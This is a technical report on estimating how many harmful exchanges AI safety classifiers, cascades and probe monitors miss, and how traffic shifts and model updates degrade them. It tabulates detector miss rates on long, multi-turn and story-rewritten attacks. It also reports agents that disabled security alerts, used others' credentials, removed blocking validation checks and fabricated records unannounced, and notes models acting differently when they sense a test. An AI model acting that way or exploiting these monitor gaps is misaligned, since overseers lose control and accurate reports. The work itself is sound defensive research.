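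Of the 10 harmful exchanges the cascade misses each day, the first stage discards 2 and the second stage clears 8. Those 8 are among roughly 499,400 cleared exchanges, a rate of about one in 62,000, compared with one in 4.75 million in the discarded traffic. A developer with a limited budget for a better reviewer would therefore find far more misses per exchange by rechecking what the second stage cleared than by rechecking what the first stage discarded.

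### When the auditor has the same blind spots

These figures assume that the reviewer recognizes every harmful exchange in the sample. OpenAI's audit sends unflagged activity to the same reviewer that handles escalated activity, so it can reveal only the misses that the reviewer would catch. If the reviewer recognized half of the harm that the first stage discards, one clean day would be consistent with up to 120 misses instead of 60, and first-stage recall could be as low as 45%. Even auditing all the traffic would not reveal a kind of harm that the reviewer never recognized.

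Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, compared an automated judge with human reviewers who read everything. The judge monitored a deployed agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 generated conversations, the judge flagged nothing, while the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. By the rule of three, the judge's recall on such defects was at most about 13%. In an earlier batch, it had caught 2 of 9 recurring problems.

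The judge had recorded many of the problems in its notes. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about mishandled confirmations or shopping carts, but its scoring form covered only intent, brand voice and personalization, and it marked 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The final check ignored these scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The zero recall is therefore a poor measure of what language models can detect, but it shows that an auditor can record a problem in its notes and still leave it out of its verdict. A developer who audits a log should read some of the notes as well as count the flags.

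Zhang and colleagues also found that the judge did best on defects visible in a single turn, such as an invented statistic, and worst on defects that required comparing several turns. An auditor that reads whole sessions, or that comes from another company, would therefore be more independent than the second stage. People reading random exchanges would avoid the model's blind spots, but even at 1,000 exchanges a day they would find a first-stage miss only about once every 13 years.

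### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

A random audit spends most of its effort on exchanges with very low scores. Misses are probably more common just below the threshold, so a developer can audit that traffic more heavily and correct for the unequal sampling afterwards. Each harmful exchange found counts as the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated misses = Σ 1 / (sampling probability).

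An exchange with a 50% chance of being selected for the audit counts as two, because on average the audit skips one similar exchange for each one it selects. Suppose the developer divides a day's discarded traffic as follows.

| Discarded traffic | Exchanges | Harmful, on average | Share audited | Weight of each find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 500,000 | 1.6 | 50% | 2 |
| Everything else | 9 million | 0.4 | 2.5% | 40 |

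This is still 475,000 exchanges a day, but the audit now finds about eight harmful ones in ten days instead of one. The estimate is still correct on average. Each day, 0.8 finds with a weight of 2 contribute 1.6 misses and 0.01 finds with a weight of 40 contribute 0.4, for a total of 2.

The weighted audit finds eight times as many harmful outputs as the uniform one, but it only cuts the variance of the estimate by about half, so it reaches the same precision in half the time. Most of the uncertainty comes from the low-scoring traffic, where a single find adds 40 to the estimated total. Developers can also use the additional finds as training examples.

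Heavier sampling near the threshold also weakens the check on exchanges that score well below it. If an audit of 225,000 of these low-scoring exchanges finds none harmful, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 120 misses a day in that traffic, twice the bound under uniform sampling. A developer should worry most about these misses, because a request disguised as a riddle may get a very low score. Every exchange therefore needs some chance of selection. If the developer audited only the traffic just below the threshold, the estimate would leave out all the harmful exchanges that the first stage had given very low scores.

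### Correcting the flag rate

Another approach starts from the flag rate, which a developer knows exactly. Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is, and Rogan and Gladen published a correction for it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the correction to language models that grade other models. It rearranges the earlier formula for the flag rate to give the prevalence π:

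π = (flag rate − f) / (r − f).

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula in terms of true and false positive rates and notes that it requires recall r to exceed the false-alarm rate f.

For the single classifier in the earlier example, with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the flag rate is 0.1009%. Subtracting 0.1% and dividing by 89.9% gives the correct prevalence of 0.001%, or 100 harmful exchanges a day. But the developer's estimate of the false-alarm rate may be slightly wrong.

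| Estimated false-alarm rate | Estimated harmful exchanges a day |
|---|---|
| 0.09% | about 1,200 |
| 0.10% | 100 |
| 0.11% | about −1,000 |

The false-alarm rate is 100 times the prevalence, so the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, and a small error in either can be larger than the difference between them. To estimate prevalence to within 50%, the developer would need to measure the false-alarm rate on about 190 million benign exchanges. The cascade does better because its false-alarm rate is only five times the prevalence, but estimating that rate at 0.006% instead of 0.005% would still make the prevalence estimate negative.

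*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, r − f, is small. In log screening, the denominator is usually large, and the problem is the numerator. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the estimate is negative, which is impossible for a prevalence, when the flag rate is below the false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to measure how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points, sets negative estimates to zero. On a deployment log, this would mean reporting no harm because the false-alarm rate was slightly overestimated.

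A developer whose staff read every flag can avoid the subtraction. If 90 flags are correct, they can divide 90 by the recall of 0.9 to get 100 harmful exchanges. This correction depends only on recall, which is what the developer was trying to find. A recall estimate from a test set also has to hold for real traffic. If the screen flags nothing, as with the coffee brand's automatic check, there is no count to correct.

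### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine a model's predictions on a large dataset with a small random sample of human labels. The estimate is

average prediction over all the data + average of (label − prediction) over the sample.

The second part corrects the model's average error, so the developer doesn't have to know its recall or false-alarm rate separately. The estimate is right on average even if the model is badly biased, as long as the labels are correct and the sample represents the same traffic. More accurate predictions make the estimate more precise. The method comes from survey statistics, where researchers have long used easily collected information about a whole population to improve estimates from a few interviews.

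Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with large samples this method has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction. Their formulas also show when the method has a higher variance than simply counting the harmful exchanges in the labeled sample. The variance of the simple count depends on how often exchanges are harmful, while the variance of the prediction-powered estimate depends mainly on how often the label and prediction disagree. In the example stream, about 10 exchanges in a million are harmful, but the cascade's verdict is wrong on about 51 in a million, nearly all of them false alarms. Using the cascade's flags as predictions would therefore give the estimate about five times the variance of the simple count.

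A later version of the method multiplies each prediction by a weight λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) notes that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight, and that a suitable weight guarantees a variance no higher than that of an estimate from the labels alone. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the best weight is approximately the cascade's precision, here 15%, when unlabeled data is plentiful and harm is rare. The developer could also have people check the flags and use only confirmed ones as predictions, so that predictions and labels would disagree only on harmful outputs the cascade missed.

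| Predictions used | Labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| All flags, full weight | about 510 |
| All flags, weight of 15% | about 86 |
| Confirmed flags only | about 10 |

The last version is the most useful. It adds the number of confirmed flags to an estimate of the misses, based on a random sample of the exchanges the cascade did not flag. The difficulty is the same as before: a random sample of 100,000 exchanges would contain one of the cascade's misses only about 10% of the time.

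When the sample contains no misses, the standard confidence interval is misleading. Its width depends on how much the errors vary within the sample, so with no errors it shrinks to almost nothing around the number of confirmed flags. This would wrongly suggest that the cascade misses nothing. The rule of three gives a more realistic upper limit of 300 misses a day. Label errors are also serious at this prevalence, because a reviewer who wrongly marks one benign exchange in 100,000 as harmful would double the estimate.

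Prediction-powered inference is better suited to common failures, such as rudeness or wrong answers, than to rare ones, such as help with weapons. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) cites stratified and weighted versions, which could use heavier sampling near the threshold. These versions still need the sample to contain some misses.

### Planted cases and replays

Developers can measure the first stage's recall, even though harmful exchanges are rare, by planting known examples in the stream. If a developer plants 300 and the first stage escalates 294, the measured recall is 98%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 96% to 99%. A random audit of the example stream would take roughly 100 days to produce an equally precise estimate. Planted cases also test the full process, including whether a reviewer notices an alert and acts on it.

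The confidence interval covers only chance variation among cases like the planted ones. Suppose the first stage catches 98% of harm of the kinds that were planted, but a fifth of real harm is of a kind nobody thought to plant, and the first stage catches only 30% of that. Overall recall would be about 84%, but the estimate would still be 98%, and planting thousands more cases of the same kinds would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate. This error is likely because developers tend to plant the same kinds of harm they trained the classifier to detect.

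Developers can better estimate how the screen handles unfamiliar cases by planting examples of harm from categories they left out of training, although this only tests categories that someone thought of.

OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Diario TI reports that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two other models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that part of this advantage came from optimizing the monitoring prompt for Sol. It did not publish the detection rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference was or how many cases the best monitor missed.

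In a replay, a developer runs new monitors on a recording of a real incident, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face break-in. Recordings contain details that the writer of a synthetic case might not have imagined. However, developers can replay only incidents that someone noticed, and these are probably easier to detect than those nobody noticed. A long incident also provides less evidence than the size of its transcript suggests. If 200 agents take part in one attack, a monitor that recognizes their shared plan may flag all of them, but this is closer to one successful test than to 200.

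OpenAI has acknowledged that it cannot yet confidently measure false-negative rates (the share of harmful cases its monitors miss) on open-ended real-world traffic without more targeted evaluations and red-teaming, according to IT Brief UK. This testing would produce better planted cases, but recall measured on them would apply only to the kinds of behavior the testers thought of or managed to provoke.

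### Looking for failures nobody listed

To find unanticipated failures, a developer can search the log for signs that something went wrong without specifying what. OpenAI did this by using reasoning models to search past ChatGPT conversations for users' reactions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) calls these models judges. They worked offline on conversations from users whose settings allowed it. The judges looked for signs that a user's mood had worsened, considered whether the assistant had caused this, and grouped the problems they found by theme.

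Conversations with worsening sentiment were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behavior. For example, the judges found a spreadsheet macro, written in response to an ambiguous request, that deleted whole rows. They also found repeated promises to work in the background, which the assistant could not do. The macro's mistake became apparent only when the user ran the code and complained, so a reviewer who saw only the exchange containing the code could easily have missed it.

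A signal that doubles the rate of violations helps when they are fairly common. For harm as rare as in the example stream, it would raise prevalence only from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000, while the first stage raises it to 1 in 5,100. Worsening sentiment could still help choose part of an audit sample, because it provides evidence that the first-stage score may lack.

OpenAI also tested the judges on a set of production conversations and red-team examples. The judges rated the severity of each problem from 0 to 7, and OpenAI compared their ratings with those of human experts. On both severity ratings and F1, GPT-5 did better than the older o3, which did better than o1. Sheahan attributes the higher F1 scores to better recall. But the test set contained a larger share of problematic behavior than production traffic does, so the judges' precision on live conversations would be lower. Recall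 on this set also covers only problems that somebody had already identified.

Another check of the judges did not depend on labeled examples. Using only the text of conversations, the judges reproduced known differences between models, such as GPT-5 being less colloquial and making fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o. This is decent evidence that they can detect widespread changes in behavior, but much weaker evidence that they can detect rare failures, which would hardly affect such comparisons.

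The judges also caught possible misuse in a conversation where the assistant polished a message asking someone for a gift card, possibly as part of a romance scam. They noticed it because the pleas for money made the user seem distressed, and Sheahan calls the catch fortunate. Developers can use searches like this to find new kinds of failure to plant and train on, but not to estimate how many failures remain.

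### OpenAI's December account

In December 2026, OpenAI described three ways it measures whether its models behave as intended: fixed tests, observation of real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehavior. Through observation, it had found an agent that disabled security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages, a misunderstanding that a test designer might never have thought of.

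OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors may miss misbehavior and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. When a safeguard blocks a model, OpenAI cannot see what the model would have done next. Internal traffic reflects how OpenAI's researchers work, so a failure rate measured there may not apply to customers.

OpenAI compares models on the same material by taking conversations from real use, removing identifying details and having each model continue from the same point. For tasks that use tools, another language model simulates the tools' responses from a snapshot of the original files and a record of the original tool calls. Otherwise the replay would fail as soon as a model made a call that wasn't in the record. Replay could also help test a monitor, because one real task can produce many different continuations. However, the monitor's recall would be meaningful only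 if someone could reliably identify the harmful continuations.

Simulated tools can also change what the agent does, because inconsistencies in their responses can reveal that the task is artificial. In an OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for ("metagaming") respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, since one might expect a model to behave better when it detects a test. If misbehavior is also more blatant in simulations, a monitor's recall on simulated incidents will overestimate its recall on real ones. The tests were still useful for comparing models, because those that scored better generally behaved better in production.

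OpenAI's auditing agents search for failures that may be too rare or too dangerous to wait for in normal use. They can change a task, observe the model's response and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records for lost data without telling the user. OpenAI can then check whether its safeguards would have caught each failure. But because the agents try to provoke these failures, OpenAI can't use the number they find to estimate how often the same failures occur, or escape detection, in ordinary use.

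## What changing traffic does to a cascade

Developers measure a cascade's recall and false alarms on past traffic, but the cascade has to screen new traffic. Distribution shift is a difference between the traffic developers used to train or calibrate a classifier and the traffic it now receives. Some shifts immediately change the computing bill or the length of the review queue. Others cause the cascade to miss harmful outputs without changing any number the developer routinely monitors.

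*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in how inputs relate to the right outputs. This distinction is too coarse for a cascade, because two changes in its inputs can affect its costs and errors quite differently.

| Change | Escalation rate and cost | False-alarm rate | Recall | Precision |
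|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm becomes rarer | almost unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | falls almost in proportion |
| New kinds of input arrive | may rise or fall | may rise or fall | may rise or fall | may rise or fall |
| The policy counts more as harmful | unchanged | almost unchanged | usually falls | stays the same or rises |
| The developer updates a model monitored by a probe | may rise or fall | usually moves with the escalation rate | usually moves with the escalation rate | may rise or fall |
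| Users adapt to the screen | almost unchanged | unchanged | falls | falls |

### When harm becomes rarer

If the number of harmful exchanges in the example stream falls from 100 a day to 10, the cascade catches about 9 a day instead of 90. Benign traffic has not changed, so the cascade still raises about 500 false alarms a day, a rate of 0.005%. But precision falls from 15% to 1.8%, and reviewers find one real case in every 57 flags instead of one in every six or seven. The escalation rate and the amount of computation stay almost the same.

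If harm became ten times as common, precision would rise to 64%. Reviewers would also have about 1,400 flags to read each day, which would take 117 hours instead of 49.

Reviewers can't tell from the flags alone why precision has fallen. Nine correct flags and 500 false ones could mean that harmful exchanges are ten times rarer, or that there are still 100 a day and recall has dropped to 9%. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, simulated ten new waves of harmful traffic on a system built around Llama Guard 3. Most of the errors were misses, which leave the number of blocks unchanged. The miss rate for unsafe items ranged from 10.5% to 40.9%, while the rate of wrongful blocks never exceeded 7%.

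### When the first stage escalates more

A cascade's error rates are averages across the kinds of traffic it screens, weighted by how common each kind is. If a new kind of exchange replaced a tenth of the example stream, and the first stage escalated 55% of the new exchanges and still 5% of the rest, the overall escalation rate would be 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55%, or 10%.

Doubling the escalation rate doubles the cost of the second stage, from 5 units per exchange to 10 at the earlier prices, and raises the total from 6 to 11. If the second stage clears all of the new material, reviewers get about 450 false alarms a day, slightly fewer than before. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of the new material, as it does with other escalated traffic, they get about 1,000, and precision drops to about 8%.

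Recall can also fall if the second stage can't keep up. Suppose the developer can review only 500,000 escalated exchanges a day and the system skips the excess at random. Half of the escalated harmful exchanges would then go unreviewed, and overall recall would fall from 90% to 45%. In log review, the excess could wait in a queue instead, but the queue would grow by 500,000 exchanges a day.

### Google DeepMind's results by type of traffic

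Kramár and colleagues tested their classifiers for cyberattack requests separately on nine kinds of prompt. They set every probe's threshold on short prompts, but the long harmless prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table below gives the false-alarm rates for six probes and one prompted language model. MultiMax is a probe with several sets of weights, here 20, that adds up the highest score each set produces anywhere in the text.

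| Classifier | Short ordinary prompts | Long ordinary prompts | Short security questions | Multi-turn security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 1.1% | 0.5% | 11% | 8% |
| Plain attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10% | 3% |
| Exponential moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 17% | 75% |
| Selected rolling-attention probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 7% | 11% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 7% | 5% |
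| MultiMax with 20 sets of weights | 1.1% | 82.1% | 6% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14% | 20% |

The next table gives the share of attacks that the same classifiers missed.

| Classifier | Short attacks | Long attacks | Multi-turn attacks | Known jailbreaks | Attacks rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 14% | 99% | 63% | 70% | 48% |
| Plain attention probe | 10% | 88% | 36% | 2% | 43% |
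| Exponential moving average | 11% | 2% | 5% | 3% | 14% |
| Selected rolling-attention probe | 9% | 3% | 26% | 2% | 42% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 29% | 3% | 36% |
| MultiMax with 20 sets of weights | 10% | 0% | 21% | 8% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 6% | 14% | 9% | 21% |

The mean linear probe missed 99% of the long attacks and the plain attention probe missed 88%. Both average over the whole prompt, which dilutes the signal from a single harmful request. The selected probe, which uses ten-token windows, missed 3%.

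Average recall over all traffic can hide a failure like this. Suppose 10 of the 100 harmful exchanges in the example stream were long attacks, and the first stage escalated only 1% of those. Overall recall would fall modestly, from 90% to about 81%, even though almost all the long attacks would get through. A real first stage would use a lower threshold than these probes did and would miss fewer long attacks, but the developer would have to test it on long prompts to know how many it still missed.

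Long prompts also pushed the false-alarm rate above its limit. The MultiMax probe flagged 1.1% of short ordinary prompts and 82% of long ones. Kramár and colleagues built the long prompts from the same pool of coding requests as the short ones, so the added code almost certainly caused the increase. A probe that relies on the highest token score is more likely to flag a longer harmless text, because more tokens could score above the threshold. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the probe would wrongly flag 0.1% of 1,000-token prompts and 59% of 900,000-token prompts.

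If even 1% of traffic were long prompts, the MultiMax probe's overall false-alarm rate would rise from 1.1% to 1.9%. A guarantee based on short prompts would not cover this increase.

A probe can raise fewer false alarms while missing most attacks. The plain attention probe wrongly flagged 0.3% of short ordinary prompts and none of the long ones, but it missed nearly nine in ten attacks in long prompts. A developer who looked only at false alarms would wrongly conclude that it did better on long prompts.

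Multi-turn attacks, which start innocently and become malicious over several turns, were hard for most of the probes. The selected probe missed 26% of them. Only 41 of the 1,969 attacks in the training data were multi-turn, so more examples might help. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% but flagged 20% of the harmless conversations. The published false-alarm rates for these conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so the test set probably contained only 61 of them. Differences of a few percentage points in these rates therefore mean little.

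After training on long prompts, the attention probe missed only 1% of the long attacks. The extra training helped much less with multi-turn attacks, and the probe still missed 29% of them. Training this way also took 22 times the resources. A developer might well accept that for a single probe, but it would be a heavy burden in a search through thousands of designs.

No method was best on every dataset. A probe designed by AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs automatically, had the lowest false-alarm rate on short ordinary prompts, at 0.1%, but it missed 32% of the multi-turn attacks. Language models also missed attacks in long prompts, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missing 55% and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missing 13%. A developer therefore has to test both stages on new kinds of traffic.

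### From WildChat to production

A calibration set can differ from live traffic even before the traffic changes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic set the thresholds of its first three systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, then reported how much production traffic each one refused. At 0.1%, each would refuse about 10,000 exchanges a day on the example stream.

| System | Refusals on production traffic | Refusals a day at that rate, on 10 million exchanges |
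|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 0.073% | 7,300 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 3,800 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 3,600 |

The comparison is least direct for the two-stage cascade, because Anthropic set only its second stage to 0.1%. The exchange classifier, which doesn't have this complication, refused production traffic about 2.6 times less often than its calibration implied. The factor was only about 1.4 for the last-generation system, so developers can't assume that one correction will work for every classifier. The systems also guarded different Claude models, whose users may have asked for different things.

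The gap meant that users met fewer refusals than planned, but it probably also reduced protection. With a lower threshold, the exchange classifier could have caught more attacks while staying within its allowance of refusals. On a product used by many chemists or security engineers, refusals could easily exceed the plan instead. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which examines jailbreak detectors that use a model's internals, recommends reporting a detector's recall for each family of attacks and the false-alarm rate it actually produces on benign traffic like that of the deployed system.

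### When the policy changes

Scores stay the same under a new policy, so the cascade escalates and flags the same exchanges at the same cost, but some of its verdicts are wrong under that policy.

Suppose a developer widens the definition of harm so that 100 more exchanges a day count as harmful. The cascade was already flagging 10 of these, so 10 false alarms become correct flags and precision rises from 15% to 17%. But the cascade now catches only 100 of 200 harmful exchanges, so recall falls from 90% to 50%. Reviewers would see the slight rise in precision but not the fall in recall.

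Sandoval and Topcu tested a real case of this kind by adding a clause under which a reply breaks the policy if it agrees to help with a harmful request, even if it contains nothing explicitly harmful. On one dataset, the classifiers Llama Guard 3 and Beaver had recall about 12 percentage points lower on this clause than on the clauses their training covered. WildGuard, whose training did cover it, caught 91% of the violations. A language model labeled the replies by applying the written policy, so these figures measure agreement with that model's labels.

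Narrowing a policy lowers the cascade's precision. If a developer decides to permit something the cascade was trained to catch, flags that used to be correct become false alarms as soon as the policy changes.

### When the monitored model is updated

A text classifier gives a text the same score whichever model wrote it, although a new model may write differently. A probe reads the monitored model's activations, so updating that model can change the probe's scores even if users send the same prompts.

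Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the effect of replacing an open model with a later version while keeping the prompts, probe and threshold fixed. They set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts before the update. In the worst case, replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with the version trained to follow instructions raised the false-alarm rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, though recall also rose from 40% to 79%. Updating from one instruction-following version of Mistral-7B to the next cut false alarms to about an eighteenth of their previous rate, but also cut recall from 74% to 37%.

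In both cases the probe still ranked harmful prompts above benign ones almost as well as before. Across all 18 tests, AUROC never moved by more than 0.006, so a developer who checked only AUROC after these updates would have found nothing wrong. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking stays the same but more benign prompts cross the threshold. For scores that follow a bell curve, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises a 1% false-alarm rate to 15%.

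In one group of nine tests, most of which replaced a base model with its instruction-following version, false alarms at least doubled in eight. In a second group of nine, which mainly updated models that already followed instructions, false alarms at least doubled in two tests, fell by more than half in one, and changed less in the other six. The second group is the better guide to routine updates because deployed models usually follow instructions already. But the groups also used different data and input formats, and Shire and Kim warn against attributing the whole difference to the kind of update.

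Shire and Kim also tried thresholds that flagged 5% of benign prompts, the first stage's escalation rate in the running example. The worst update raised that rate to roughly 26%, and the update that reduced false alarms cut it to about 0.5%. In the example cascade, the cost per exchange would rise from 6 units to about 27 in the first case and fall to about 1.5 in the second. The drop in cost is more dangerous, because the developer may welcome it while the first stage discards harmful exchanges it used to escalate.

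In a system like Anthropic's production cascade, which averages the two stages' scores, the shift would also affect the final decision. If an update raised all the probe's logits by 2, the final logit of every escalated exchange would rise by 1.1, because the probe has a weight of 0.55.

Other updates damage the ranking itself. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, then altered the models in twelve ways. Fine-tuning lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, while quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, did so in only 1% to 3%. Across all the updates, the median probe for harmful requests lost 10 percentage points of recall at a 1% false-alarm rate. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) similarly found that ordinary probes lost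 roughly 8 to 10 points of AUROC after fine-tuning of one small model, with no comparable loss from quantization.

By Duan's criteria, none of Shire and Kim's probes would count as damaged. Differences between the probes may explain part of the disagreement. Duan trained each probe on at most 700 examples and read only the prompt's last token, while Shire and Kim used 3,200 prompts and averaged over many tokens, which probably makes a probe steadier. The kinds of update also differed. Developers therefore can't assume that a probe will keep working after fine-tuning as well as the one in the cipher experiment did.

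### Changes over months

No study published in 2026 appears to have followed a deployed safety classifier's misses and false alarms over several months. Anthropic's shadow deployment lasted one month and produced a single average flag rate, which can't show a trend.

The closest substitute is *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), which reconstructs a stream of queries from 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign WildChat queries, all dated between February and December 2023. Some of the jailbreaks came from a website where users voted for the ones that worked, and the researchers sampled these in proportion to their votes to imitate how attacks spread. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

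That is 27 times as many misses, but the increase would be very hard to notice from the flags. If the example cascade's recall fell by the same proportion, it would catch about 85 harmful exchanges a day instead of 90, and that number already varies by about 9 from day to day by chance.

The 5.5% is not a reliable forecast for a current system, because the data are from 2023, about one query in six is a jailbreak, and the detector had only a month of training data. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers do not tailor their jailbreaks to the detector. Users who do adapt to a screen invalidate any recall estimate based on past data, because those data do not include their new behavior.

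The screen can also change while the traffic stays the same, particularly if the developer rents a classifier from another company. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites 2023 work in which scores from Perspective API, a hosted service that rates how toxic a text is, changed enough between evaluation periods to alter the ranking of the language models being tested. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) describes AI Watchman, a 2025 project that tracks what different models refuse and detects unannounced policy changes. Tracking refusals can show that a system's behavior has changed, but not how much harm the system misses.

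## Detecting drift and resetting thresholds

A developer can check the distribution of the cascade's scores, its escalation rate and its flag rate every day without anyone reading an exchange. A sudden change in any of them usually means that the traffic or one of the models has changed. But harmful exchanges that the cascade misses barely affect these numbers, so a developer who resets thresholds to keep the numbers steady can lose recall without noticing.

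### Signals that need no labels

Chance has very little effect on the escalation rate of a system that screens 10 million exchanges a day. If exchanges were independent, the example's first stage would escalate 500,000 a day, give or take about 700, so chance would almost certainly not explain an increase of 5,000. The increase might only reflect the day of the week, though, so a developer should compare each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks. The number of flags varies more relative to its size, at about 590 a day, give or take 24.

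Suppose flags rise from 590 a day to 680. Harm may have doubled, raising the number of correct flags from 90 to 180, or the false-alarm rate may have risen from 0.005% to 0.0059%, raising the number of false flags from 500 to 590. Only a review of the flags can distinguish the two causes, because the total is the same in both cases. In a random sample of 100 flags, reviewers would find about 26 correct ones if harm had doubled and about 13 if false alarms had increased. Reading the sample would take about eight hours.

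Comparing whole score distributions can miss a change above the threshold. A common method, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, measures the largest difference between two sets in the share of exchanges below any given score. Suppose the share of exchanges above a threshold doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% and nothing else changes. The largest difference is then 0.1 percentage points, which the test would usually fail to detect even with a million scores from each period. Counting the exchanges above the threshold would make the increase obvious, with about 1,000 before and 2,000 after.

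The test also flags harmless changes. Shire and Kim tried it on probes after model updates, using the scores of stored benign prompts. It caught most of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, but it cleared only 54% of the others. A check that estimated the new false-alarm rate from the mean and standard deviation of the same scores caught 92% of those cases and cleared 90% of the rest. A check based on AUROC caught 2% of them.

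Stored exchanges also help a developer find out why scores have changed. If the developer scores the same exchanges every week, those scores can change only when the classifier or the monitored model changes. If they stay the same while live scores change, the traffic has changed.

### Tests that a developer can run every day

The 5% error rate of an ordinary statistical test applies to a single look at the data. A developer who ran one on each day's traffic for a year would expect about 18 false alerts. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a related mistake, recalculating a standard confidence bound as data accumulated. When they checked the bound once, it was wrong 10% of the time, as intended, but when they checked it continuously, the chance that it had been wrong at some point quickly rose above 10%.

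Their solution is a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a stated probability. The test works as follows.

1. Before deployment, use labeled examples to calculate an upper bound U on the error rate.
2. After each new labeled example or batch, recalculate a lower bound L_t on the error rate since deployment.
3. Raise an alert if L_t > U + tolerance.

If the error rate has not risen by more than the tolerance, the chance that the test ever raises an alert is at most δ, however often the developer checks. The test allows labels to arrive late and in batches, which suits a review queue. The tolerance keeps the test from reacting to harmless shifts. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits and tested whether a classifier's error rate had risen by 10 percentage points. Only one distortion, moving the digits within the image, consistently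 triggered an alert, although a person would arguably find it the mildest.

Separate tests for false alarms, based on reviewed flags, and for misses, based on planted cases, detect drift in log screening better than a single test of the total error rate. Nearly all the errors are false alarms, so the total changes little even when recall drops sharply. The example cascade is wrong on 51 exchanges in a million, and if recall fell by half, from 90% to 45%, that number would rise only to about 55.

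A betting example shows why such tests stay valid however often a developer checks them. A gambler starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets that something has changed. The odds are fair if nothing has, in which case the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 100 units is at most 1%. A developer can therefore raise an alert when it does.

Suppose the first stage normally misses 2% of planted cases and the developer bets that the rate has risen to 20%. Each miss multiplies the money by 0.20/0.02, or 10, and each catch multiplies it by 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82. If the miss rate is 20% from the start, the money grows from 1 unit to the alert threshold of 100 after roughly 20 planted cases on average. But if 100 normal cases come first, including two misses, the money shrinks to about a four-millionth of a unit, and detecting the change takes roughly 70 cases after the rate rises.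 At 20 planted cases a day, the alert would come on the fourth day after the change instead of the first.

To avoid this delay, a developer can keep starting new bets. The guarantee then becomes a minimum average time between false alerts, rather than a limit on the chance of ever raising one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected detection delay still shrinks as the increase in error grows.

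### Conformal martingales

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) bet on conformal p-values, here calculated by ranking each new labeled example's prediction error among earlier errors. If nothing has changed, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. One simple bet multiplies the current total by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 by 0.6. Fourteen p-values of 0.1 in a row would turn a starting stake of 1 into more than 100. The running total is called a martingale because, if nothing has changed, its expected next value is its current value.

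A martingale of this kind reacts to any change, including a harmless one. WATCH therefore gives more weight to earlier examples that resemble the new traffic. It also runs a second martingale on the inputs alone, and the two martingales together suggest what caused a change.

| Inputs-only martingale | Weighted martingale | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No alert | The inputs have changed, but reweighting compensates |
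| Detects a change | Alert | The inputs have changed too much for reweighting |
| No change | Alert | The right answers have changed for the same inputs |

A new policy would fall in the last row. An alert there tells the developer to revise the labels instead of collecting more traffic.

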